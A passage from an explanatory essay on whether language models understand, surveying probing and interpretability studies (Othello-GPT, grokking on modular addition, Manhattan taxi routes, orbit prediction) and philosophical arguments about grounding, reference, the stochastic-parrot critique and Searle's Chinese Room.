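Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection to calling this understanding. Someone could train a classifier to find jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation, but few people would say the simulation understands jet streams. Perhaps the network contains the board only in the way the simulation contains jet streams. The objection looked stronger at first because only probes with a hidden layer could recover the board well. Linear probes, which add up weighted numbers, always got at least 20% of the squares wrong.

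Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network tracks whether a disk belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The same internal direction therefore stands for black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe for color can't adjust for the switch. Its accuracy was about 75%, roughly what it would score by identifying the empty squares and guessing the color of the rest at random. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99.6%. They could also flip a disk in the network's internal representation of the board by adding one list of numbers to its activations, with an average of 0.10 errors per position.

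The board is therefore explicit in a way that the jet stream may not be. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features, so the result isn't specific to one network. The objection still has some force. Changing the winds in a climate simulation changes its forecasts, so the simulated jet stream also guides what the simulation does. Defenders of the internal-model account must either grant that a good climate simulation has some understanding of the atmosphere or add a condition for understanding that the simulation doesn't meet. A defender of the ability account could instead point out that the simulation can't do much with jet streams beyond forecasting.

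### From a memorized table to a rule

Othello-GPT learned to track facts. The best example of a network learning a rule comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and others trained a one-layer network on sums that wrap around at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network saw only some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

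It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as a student who had memorized the answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden change "grokking". By examining the weights and switching off parts of the network, the team worked out how it was now adding:

1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, where 113 steps make a full turn, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
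2. It combines the two angles using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. The number k sets how fast the angle goes around the circle.

Nothing in this procedure divides by 113 and takes the remainder. The circle takes care of that, because 126 steps end at the same place as 13. A single value of k would be too imprecise, though, as the scores for 55 + 71 show:

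| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 2.44 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.85 |

With k = 1, the neighboring answer 14 scores almost as well as 13. With k = 2, so does 69, on the other side of the circle. Only the right answer scores well for every k. (The three values here are just an illustration. The real network used five.)

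The team also tracked the change from table to rule by switching off, at different stages of training, either the parts that carry out the rule or everything else. The rule had been forming for a long time while the memorized answers were still in place, and test accuracy jumped only when training removed those answers. This is close to what Wilkenfeld describes, where a large store of facts is replaced by something much smaller that can generate them all.

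Besides minimizing prediction error, the training penalized large weights, a technique called "weight decay", and the networks grokked consistently only with that penalty. Once a network gets every training sum right, replacing its table with a rule can do little to improve its accuracy on those sums. The experiment shows that training can find a general rule when something rewards simplicity, though it tested only a tiny network on a single task. Beckmann and Queloz cite later work suggesting that large language models also use circular representations of this kind in ordinary addition.

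### Taxi routes through an impossible city

A network can produce legal moves without a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that contains no information about the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

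"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes a stricter test of whether a system has a sound world model. If two histories lead to the same situation, the same continuations are possible, so the system should accept the same continuations after both. The paper applies the test to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. For these trips, the situation is the current intersection and the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random routes.

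| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read correctly by a probe | Same continuations from the same situation | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | at least 99% |

All three networks are excellent by the usual measures. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. But it failed badly when the researchers occasionally replaced its chosen turn with another legal one.

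The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route network's directions, using real streets wherever they could. Some streets labeled northwest ran east, and some would have had to pass above others. Occasional mistakes in copying directions from a correct map wouldn't explain this, because when the team added errors at the same rate to true routes, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

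The study's best-known result, the strange map, comes from the random-route network, which handled detours best. It still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were replaced at random. The test for matching continuations is also strict. In the main results, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%, so it is penalized for giving an impossible turn a 2% chance, even though it would hardly ever choose that turn. The random-route network seems to have a usable map with many errors, while the other two networks have something closer to a collection of good routes.

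When the team gave Othello-GPT the same test, the version trained on random games passed, and it kept playing almost perfectly after forced, unusual moves. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games failed the test and broke down immediately after such moves. The championship set was far smaller, which may explain much of the difference. But in the taxi study, too, aimless data produced the most coherent world model. People write with a purpose, so ordinary text is more like championship games than random ones, although there is vastly more of it.

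### Kepler without Newton

In 2025 some of the same researchers turned to physics. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton's laws also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of the two a network trained on orbits resembles. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

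They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Someone who had worked out Newton's mechanics would need very few examples. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's formula makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they repeated the exercise with a program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered the correct law every time.

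A reply came in 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the positions had been turned into tokens. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and before training the network has no information about which bins are next to each other. Even after training, it had only a rough sense of the order, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What they found inside then depended on how far back the network could look:

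| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

When the network was given a long series of positions, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When it was given only two, the minimum that Newton's laws require, it computed forces. The version that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions.

This weakens the original result as evidence against prediction training. In the simulations of Vafa's team, planets orbit their sun without pulling on each other, so a network that learned Kepler's ellipses could predict the orbits exactly, and learning Newton's law wouldn't improve its predictions. A fairer test would use planets heavy enough to disturb each other's orbits, because Newton's law would still predict their motion but ellipses wouldn't. The reply is also limited because Liu and colleagues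 found the forces in the network with linear probes but didn't alter them to see whether the predictions would change. They also gave the network considerable help by choosing a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws require two.

Vafa's team also gave networks trained on Othello small new tasks that depended on the board. The networks tended to treat different boards as the same if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one network to draw the full board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. These results show that networks don't readily reuse the whole board for new tasks, which is compatible with the earlier evidence that Othello-GPT used an internal board to choose moves.

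### Several mechanisms at once

Large language models are messier than the modular-addition network, which learned one neat procedure. Beckmann and Queloz summarize a 2025 study in which researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is around 92. At the same time, others determine how the number ends, and one of them finds the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. Claude 3.5 also uses at least two pathways to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of every sport, while the name raises the probability of basketball and lowers that of the alternatives.

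Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of good mechanisms, memorized answers and shallow rules of thumb, with little central control. They think this complicates the question of whether it understands. People also use rules of thumb, but they can notice when two conflict and override one, and they look for a few principles that explain many things. Nobody can tell from a model's right answer alone which mechanism produced it.

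The addition example seems harmless, however. The method is sound because only one number within five of the estimate has the correct last digit, and a person who used it in their head would get full credit. The modular-addition network combined five circles in much the same way.

A mixture of mechanisms counts against understanding when a worse one determines the output. Beckmann and Queloz give an example from logic. Researchers found a part of a language model that correctly follows the form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument with the absurd premise "All vegetations are institutions" than a valid one about apples and fruit. Othello-GPT has a milder version of the problem. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier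 layer than the one where it finished working out the board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut is usually enough.

On the internal-model account, it makes little sense to judge whether a language model understands as a whole. Claude 3.5 could have a good model of addition and a poor one of logical form. Even within one topic, whether it understands may depend on which internal pathway determines its answer to a given question.

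### "Just a next-token predictor"

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that the task a system was trained on should not be confused with what goes on inside it. He is replying to people who think there is no need to search for a model inside the system, because engineers trained it to predict the next token and so it can contain only predictions.

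Alexander compares training on prediction to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction. Someone doing a math problem isn't thinking about either, even though evolution built the brain they are using. Between evolution and thinking, Alexander adds the level of learning. On a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensations and adjusting itself when it is wrong. A child learns addition partly because it predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". So people also learn by predicting, as language models do, but neither needs to be calculating the odds of the next item while thinking.

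He supports this with other Anthropic research, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This task is plainly next-token prediction, but the researchers found that Claude does it in a way nobody could have deduced from the training goal. It represents the number of characters so far as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and rotates such curves to compare the count with the length of the line.

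Alexander is right about the logic, and his argument doesn't depend on predictive coding being true. Millière and Buckner call the view he opposes the redescription fallacy. Othello-GPT is enough to refute the general claim that training on prediction rules out an internal model, since it was trained only to predict moves and contains a representation of the board.

Alexander says that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model", but the argument about levels doesn't make that probable. The program that picks columns at random predicts legal moves very well without a world model. Whether training on prediction produces one depends on how much it would improve the predictions, given the data and the network.

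The training goal also shapes what the network learns. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model will never learn a distinction that makes no difference to its predictions. The Othello networks that merged boards with the same legal moves fit this well. Two such boards can lead to different moves later on, but the network can reread the whole list of moves each time, so it has less need to distinguish the boards now. Evolution shaped people in a similar way, and they still crave sugar when food is plentiful. Alexander allows for this, since he expects the strengths and weaknesses of humans and AIs to depend on what each had to predict. His argument refutes the claim that language models can contain only predictions, but experiments are needed to find out what else they contain.

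### What would count as a pass, and why probes mislead

On the internal-model account, a fair test of understanding would start with a precise description of the structure the network is supposed to have learned, written before anyone looks inside. A probe should then read that structure from the trained network far better than from an untrained one. Changing one part of the network's representation of the structure should change its outputs in the way the altered structure implies, including in situations that never occur in the training data. The network should give the same continuations for different histories that lead to the same situation. For deeper understanding, it should also learn new tasks quickly when they depend on the same structure.

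The modular-addition network does best, because researchers can write down its whole procedure and check it. The random-game version of Othello-GPT passes every test except the new tasks, on which similar networks did poorly. The taxi networks fail the test of treating the same situation alike, though the one trained on random routes fails by much less. A network would clearly fail if its outputs stayed the same when researchers changed the supposed model inside it, or if its answers fit a different structure each time, as happened with the five laws of gravity.

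Probes alone can't show whether a network has the right model inside, because they can give both false positives and false negatives. A probe recovered the current intersection from the taxi networks at least 91% of the time, even in the two that had no usable map. Location is only part of a map, and the probe tested for nothing else. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. The linear probes for black and white disks gave a false negative because the researchers had described the board differently from the way the network represents it. If nobody had thought of "mine" and "yours", the 75% might still be taken as evidence that the network has no simple board inside.

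Interventions are better evidence, but they too require a researcher to know what to look for and what effect the intervention should have. In Othello, anyone can compute the correct board and list the legal moves. But for most of what people ask language models about, such as the causes of inflation or a friend's bad mood, nobody has a complete description to compare with what is inside the model.

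## Understanding as a connection between words and the world

A scientist filled in the look-up table for falling objects from recorded falls. A random number generator could, by coincidence, print a second table with the same entries. The two tables would give the same answers and have the same contents, so neither the ability account nor the internal-model account could rank one above the other. Yet only the first would have any connection to falling objects. Chen and colleagues call a requirement that separates such cases "etiology-based", meaning that it concerns how a system came by its abilities or its inner model. Either account could include such a requirement.

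When people apply this requirement to language models, they usually ask for grounding, a link between words and the things the words are about. A person can link the word "dog" to dogs they have seen, heard and touched, while a model trained only on text has only what people have written about dogs.

### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese characters, and the learner could keep looking up words forever without learning what any of them stand for. An adult who speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have done with some ancient scripts, because they already know the sorts of things people write about, but someone with no first language would have nowhere to start. Harnad called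 this the symbol grounding problem.

Harnad was writing about the AI programs of his time, which rearranged symbols according to rules. He built on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about whether following such rules is enough to have a mind. His solution was to connect a small set of words directly to the senses and use them to define the others. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes", and will recognize a zebra the first time they see one. So most words don't need a direct connection to the senses, as long as some have one.

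Millière and Buckner place a model trained only on text in much the same position as Harnad's learner. It can learn which tokens tend to follow which, but it seems never to connect any of them to a thing. On Harnad's view, training on the web doesn't solve this problem. The web is far richer than a dictionary, with stories, measurements, arguments and eyewitness reports, but it still only connects words to other words.

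### The octopus argument

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this worry into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for "natural language understanding". It has five steps:

1. Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as ink marks, sounds or bytes.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and communicative intents. An intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it is usually about something outside language. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, so meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), each joining an expression to an intent.
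3. To understand an expression is to find the intent behind it.
4. A language model's training data contains expressions without the intents.
5. Nobody can learn how two kinds of thing pair up from examples of only one kind, so a language model can't learn meaning from its training.

They illustrated it with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself, and it manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it worked. The octopus can't build it because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, though A might accept a vague compliment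 as a reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for advice, and the octopus can't give any that is useful.

Step 5 is the weakest. People often learn about something hidden from its effects, and Othello-GPT likewise recovered the board from lists of moves. Communicative intents shape what people write, so text carries evidence of them, and a good enough predictor might recover much about them. Bender and Koller can answer that the network recovered only the structure of the board. It could not have learned from the moves that the squares belong to a board game rather than, say, a parking lot where cars change color. A learner needs something besides form to connect structure to things.

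They accepted that data containing more than form, such as text paired with pictures, could supply some of what is missing. Bender has also pointed out that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone. This supports the claim that human learners need interaction, but it is weaker evidence about systems trained on far more words than any child hears.

The argument also made predictions that failed. As a commenter notes in the discussion of *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Bender and Koller held that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI described the same year, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when its prompt included a few examples. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller meant the octopus to stand for language models, but it overheard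 only two people, while the web contains thousands of pages on bear attacks. A defender could use this difference to explain why the octopus would fail and a language model wouldn't, but then the octopus no longer represents language models. The steps about meaning survive the failed predictions because they concern what understanding is, but the story can no longer support them by showing a gap in performance.

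### What the "stochastic parrot" claim is

In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the worry its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They argued that its text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so.

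The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio goes through this passage sentence by sentence in *🎯🦜* (2026). He argues that the data preserves the wording of people's exchanges but not the intent, answering the objection that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He finds the passage's denial about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because companies use human ratings to fit a model's output to an imagined reader.

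The general claim that language models have no world model looks wrong, since Othello-GPT's predictions depend on an internal representation of the board. Salvaggio argues more narrowly that a language model's text may rest on a picture of the world, but that this picture comes from how people talk, with all their biases and omissions, and can be inaccurate. That is true, but it is also true of anyone who learns about a distant country from books.

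Two of the original authors returned to the phrase in 2026, Bender in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* and Margaret Mitchell in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*. Mitchell applies the phrase to language models and not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them. She writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent program is intelligent, which she calls "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name." She is right that fluency doesn't prove intelligence, but this doesn't show that fluent programs aren't intelligent.

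In a passage quoted under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, one of the authors explains that "parroting" means repeating shorter spans of text according to how probable they are after what came before, and that developers don't design the models to play back text word for word.

*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) argues that systems called "AI" do not answer questions or even make "mistakes", and that describing them this way hides how far "probabilistic automation systems" differ from human thinking. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) adds that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, so a claim about what "AI" understands has no clear subject.

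Critics complain that the slogan covers too much. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* finds at least seven claims behind it. One is that language models only record how often tokens follow each other, which the essay describes as refuted. Another is that language is a social practice in which speakers are accountable for what they say, and a model can't be held accountable. Engineering progress could not refute this claim, but it is more about a model's social standing than its abilities. The list omits grounding, which a commenter added.

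### Meaning from the relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject step 2 of the octopus argument. In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they argue that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics. For example, someone who knows that a debtor owes a creditor, that repayment cancels a debt, and that interest makes it grow knows most of what "debt" means, although nobody can point at a debt. Piantadosi and Hill give as examples "justice", which has no clear object in the world, and "perpetual motion machine", which refers to nothing because no such machine can exist. People use concepts when they write, so text contains rich evidence about how concepts relate. A model can therefore learn meanings from text without seeing what the words refer to.

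The reply works best for words like "debt" and worst for words like "red". Millière and Buckner list several difficulties. Ned Block, who developed a version of this view, wondered whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. If every relation contributes to a word's meaning, any change of belief slightly changes the meaning of every word, so no two people ever mean quite the same thing. Relations among symbols also don't obviously explain what makes a sentence true. Block's version included links from the senses and to action, which a text-only model lacks.

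Relations among words can greatly narrow down what the words might refer to, but they can't connect the words to the world by themselves. Suppose a learner knows only that north is opposite south, and east is opposite west. There are 24 ways to match the four words to the four real directions, and eight of them fit both facts. More text adds more constraints, such as that the sun rises in the east, but "sun" and "rises" also have to be matched to something in the world. If someone points north and says "north", only two of the eight matches remain. If they then point east and say "east", only the right one is left. The example suggests that a learner who already knows how the words relate to each other needs very little contact with the world to learn what they refer to.

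### Reference inherited from the people who wrote the text

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), look for the missing connection between words and the world in the training text itself. They draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that a speaker can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it. Someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" and knows only that he was a physicist still refers to Richard Feynman, because a chain of use links the speaker, through other speakers, to the people who first gave him the name. This holds even if everything the speaker believes about Feynman is false.

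People with such links wrote the text that language models learn from. If a model counts as part of their linguistic community, its word "Feynman" may refer to Feynman, as theirs does. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him. A language model's use of "Churchill", however, depends on millions of sentences by people who were writing about him.

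The main difficulty is that Kripke's chain requires each new speaker to intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and it isn't clear that language models have intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several ways around this. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because engineers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald treat language models as a cultural technology, like a library, whose output has meaning because people put it there.

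New names are harder to explain because they have no earlier users to inherit a meaning from. A model might, for example, draw a castle out of keyboard characters and name one of its towers. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that if the best explanation of a model's behavior mentions beliefs and intentions, then the model has them, including the intention to name the tower. Pepp prefers an explanation based on a simpler ability, that of having a particular thing "in mind". Both suggestions make the reply less attractive, because it originally needed nothing from the model's own mind.

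For the question of understanding, the reply's bigger weakness is that people can refer to things without understanding them, as Kripke's examples were meant to show. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. By the same reasoning, a model's words may refer to elms even if it understands nothing about trees. The philosopher Emma Borg similarly accepts that a model's sentences have ordinary meanings, borrowed from the community, but denies that the model has the kind of mental content that conscious understanding requires. If the reply succeeds, it shows that the model's output has meaning, but not that the model understands it.

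### A job acquired through training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first posted in 2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look at what a model's inner states are for, using a theory that philosophers developed for animals. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies but occasionally to a bee. If the state stood for whatever triggered it, it would stand for "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong. Philosophers usually solve this problem by looking at the state's history. Evolution kept the state because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and the frog makes a mistake when a bee triggers it.

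In a language model, training takes the place of evolution. Prediction training keeps whatever lowers the log loss, so the states it shapes seem to have only the function of predicting words, as the philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued. Mollo and Millière think further training can give some states the function of tracking facts about the world. When people rate a model's answers and prefer accurate ones, training keeps some inner states because they help the model get the facts right. Mollo and Millière add that prediction training alone may also give states this function in limited areas.

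Schüle (2024) disagrees in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, arguing that training on human preferences mostly controls what a model outputs and changes its internal representations little. He adds that early GPT models had similar semantic abilities before developers introduced this training. If that is right, the training should make little difference to whether a model's words have meaning or what they mean. Mollo and Millière could answer that an old structure can take on a new function with little change, as feathers that once kept animals warm later helped them fly.

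A more serious problem is that raters reward what they believe and what they like to hear. If training kept a state for this reason, the state's function may be to track what raters approve of, which raises the same question as the frog's "fly or bee". Automatic checks, such as running a program to see if it works, avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they connect a model to computers and numbers rather than to things like bears and coconuts.

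The theory suggests a test, which Millière and Buckner describe for grammar. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers use a probe to see whether the model's inner state marks the subject as plural. If it does, they change that marking to singular and leave everything else alone. If the model then gets the verb right, that is evidence that it had represented the subject wrongly and that this caused the error. Researchers could try the same with facts, such as which city is a country's capital. For people who accept the theory of jobs, a success would count against Bender and Inie's claim that these systems don't make "mistakes". For anyone else, it would show only what caused the wrong output.

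### Colors and compass points

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much of the world's structure a model can recover from text alone. They gave models a few examples that linked a word to a position in a small grid written out in characters. After seeing what "left" meant, for example, a model had to apply "right". They also tested compass directions and colors, writing the colors as RGB codes, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. The smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often name directions and colors missing from its examples.

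A model might have memorized color codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated whole domains. If every direction turns by the same amount, the old associations are wrong but the relations still hold. GPT-3 did much better on rotated worlds than on worlds where the words were assigned at random. This suggests it had learned the pattern of relations and needed only a few links to line it up, as in the example of the compass. A skeptic can reply that the grids and codes were also text, so the model only matched one set of symbols to another. The result is old and doesn't show that a text-only model knows what red looks like, but it does show that a model trained on text can need little else to connect its words to the world.

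Other experiments suggest the same thing. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on text arrange color words somewhat as people perceive the colors, and that the match is better for warm colors than for cool ones. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2023), Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colors, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations. The answers correlated with people's judgments in all six areas. The researchers could also reconstruct the color wheel, where purple joins red to blue, from the models' color judgments.

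Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that adults blind from birth and sighted adults reason about color in similar ways. Both groups expect two fruits of the same kind to share a color but don't expect this of two cars, and they give similar explanations. Most people would say that the blind participants understand color words at least partly, so understanding a word doesn't always require direct experience of what it refers to. This doesn't show that text alone is enough, because blind people have other senses and have spent their lives with people who see.

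### What pictures, tools and bodies add

Many current models learn from images as well as text. An image is more directly linked to a scene than a description is, because light from the scene produced it. Images can also show things that people rarely bother to write down, such as that people can see into a transparent bag. But training on images doesn't always help. In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4, which had trained on images, showed no special improvement on visual judgments. Its answers about colors were similar whether it saw them or only read descriptions of them.

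A larger study, *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer effect. It compared how people and models rate about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that don't involve the body, less close on the senses, and least close on actions, such as how much a word has to do with using the hands or feet. Models trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities. We would expect this pattern if text carries less information about bodily experience. But the study measured similarity to human ratings, and a system could understand an action well while rating it differently.

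Tools link a model to the present state of the world. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define agents as systems that act, observe the effects of their actions and use the feedback to adapt. They call the program that connects a language model to its tools a "harness". In Salvaggio's example, a model checks a live timetable to find out whether a train has left. Salvaggio doesn't think this changes much at the level of meaning, because the timetable reaches the model as more text.

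Salvaggio's train example involves two kinds of link between words and the world: one to what trains are like, and one to where a particular train is now. A model that looks up the timetable has the second link, because its answer changes when the train is late. No fixed collection of text can provide that. A passenger who reads the departure board also gets the news as text, but the passenger has experience of trains, which the model may lack. The second link belongs to the model and the harness together, which fits Mitchell's distinction between a language model and an AI system.

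Robots can also connect words to the consequences of physical action. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model trained on text and images from the web and training it further on recordings of a robot arm at work, with each movement written as a string of tokens. In one demonstration, a person told the arm to pick up the extinct animal, and it picked up a plastic dinosaur from among the objects on a table. The model had learned to link "extinct" with dinosaurs from the web data, and tokens with movements from the robot recordings. Harnad's learner combines links in the same way when they recognize a zebra from a description. The RT-2 example is small, but the word "dinosaur" clearly played a part in the robot's picking up the toy.

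Even a body does not guarantee grounding. A thermostat senses its surroundings and acts on them, but hardly anyone thinks it understands heat. Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of grounding they have in mind, because they think it depends on the function that training has given to a system's internal states. Yann LeCun's demand that AI learn from the physical world is mainly about what a system could then do, rather than whether its words are grounded.

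### What no test of behavior can settle

Behavioral tests can show how much of the structure of color a model has learned, how many examples it needs to connect words to a camera or a robot, and whether images improve its answers. These results are relevant to Bender and Koller's predictions and to Harnad's claim that some contact with the world is necessary, but they can't be used to choose between theories that say the words of two identical systems may differ in meaning.

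In a thought experiment, Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which looks and tastes like water, is a different substance called XYZ. People there call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ. Suppose the two planets' libraries matched letter for letter before either planet had chemistry, and engineers later trained one model on each of those libraries in exactly the same way. The two models would have the same weights and give the same probabilities for every prompt. If a model's words inherit their reference from the writers, one model's "water" would refer to H₂O and the other's to XYZ. Only records of where the books came from could tell the models apart, because no question or probe would reveal a difference.

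Two other questions are also about which theory of meaning to accept. One is whether reference requires an intention, and the other is whether training gives an inner state a function or merely causes it. Evidence can still make a theory more or less attractive, since a theory that helps explain when a system succeeds and fails has an advantage over a bare definition.

The commenter who added grounding to the list of parrot claims draws a related distinction between people who say that language requires a shared social life. Some are making a claim about how language works, and fluent models are evidence against it. Others define "language" so that only members of a community can have it, so no performance would show that an outsider has it. The octopus argument can be read either way. If it is a claim about how language works, advice that saves A from the bear would be evidence that the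 octopus had learned what some of the words mean. If it relies on the definition, the octopus could save A every time without understanding "bear".

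## Understanding as something that needs a conscious mind

Some philosophers would deny that a machine understands anything about bears, even if it answered every question about them well, had an accurate internal model of them, and connected the word "bear" to real bears through a camera. They think understanding requires a mind, and many add that the mind must be conscious. The best-known argument on this side is John Searle's Chinese Room.

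### Searle in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to story-reading programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale. A story might describe a man who is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

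Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. Using the rules, he identifies the incoming symbols only by their shapes and works out which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and he is handing back answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English in the ordinary way. To people outside, his answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. A computer following the same rules does nothing that he isn't doing, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either.

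He later set out the reasoning step by step in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990):

1. Programs are purely formal. They work on symbols without regard to meaning, which Searle calls syntax.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, which he calls semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore no program is enough, by itself, for a mind.

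A separate argument concerns brains:

5. Brains cause minds.
6. Therefore anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains.

Searle uses the room to support step 3. Step 4 is narrower than many people who cite it suppose. It contradicts what Searle calls "strong AI", the view that running the right program is all there is to having a mind. It leaves open whether computers can think, because something about a computer besides its program might enable it to think.

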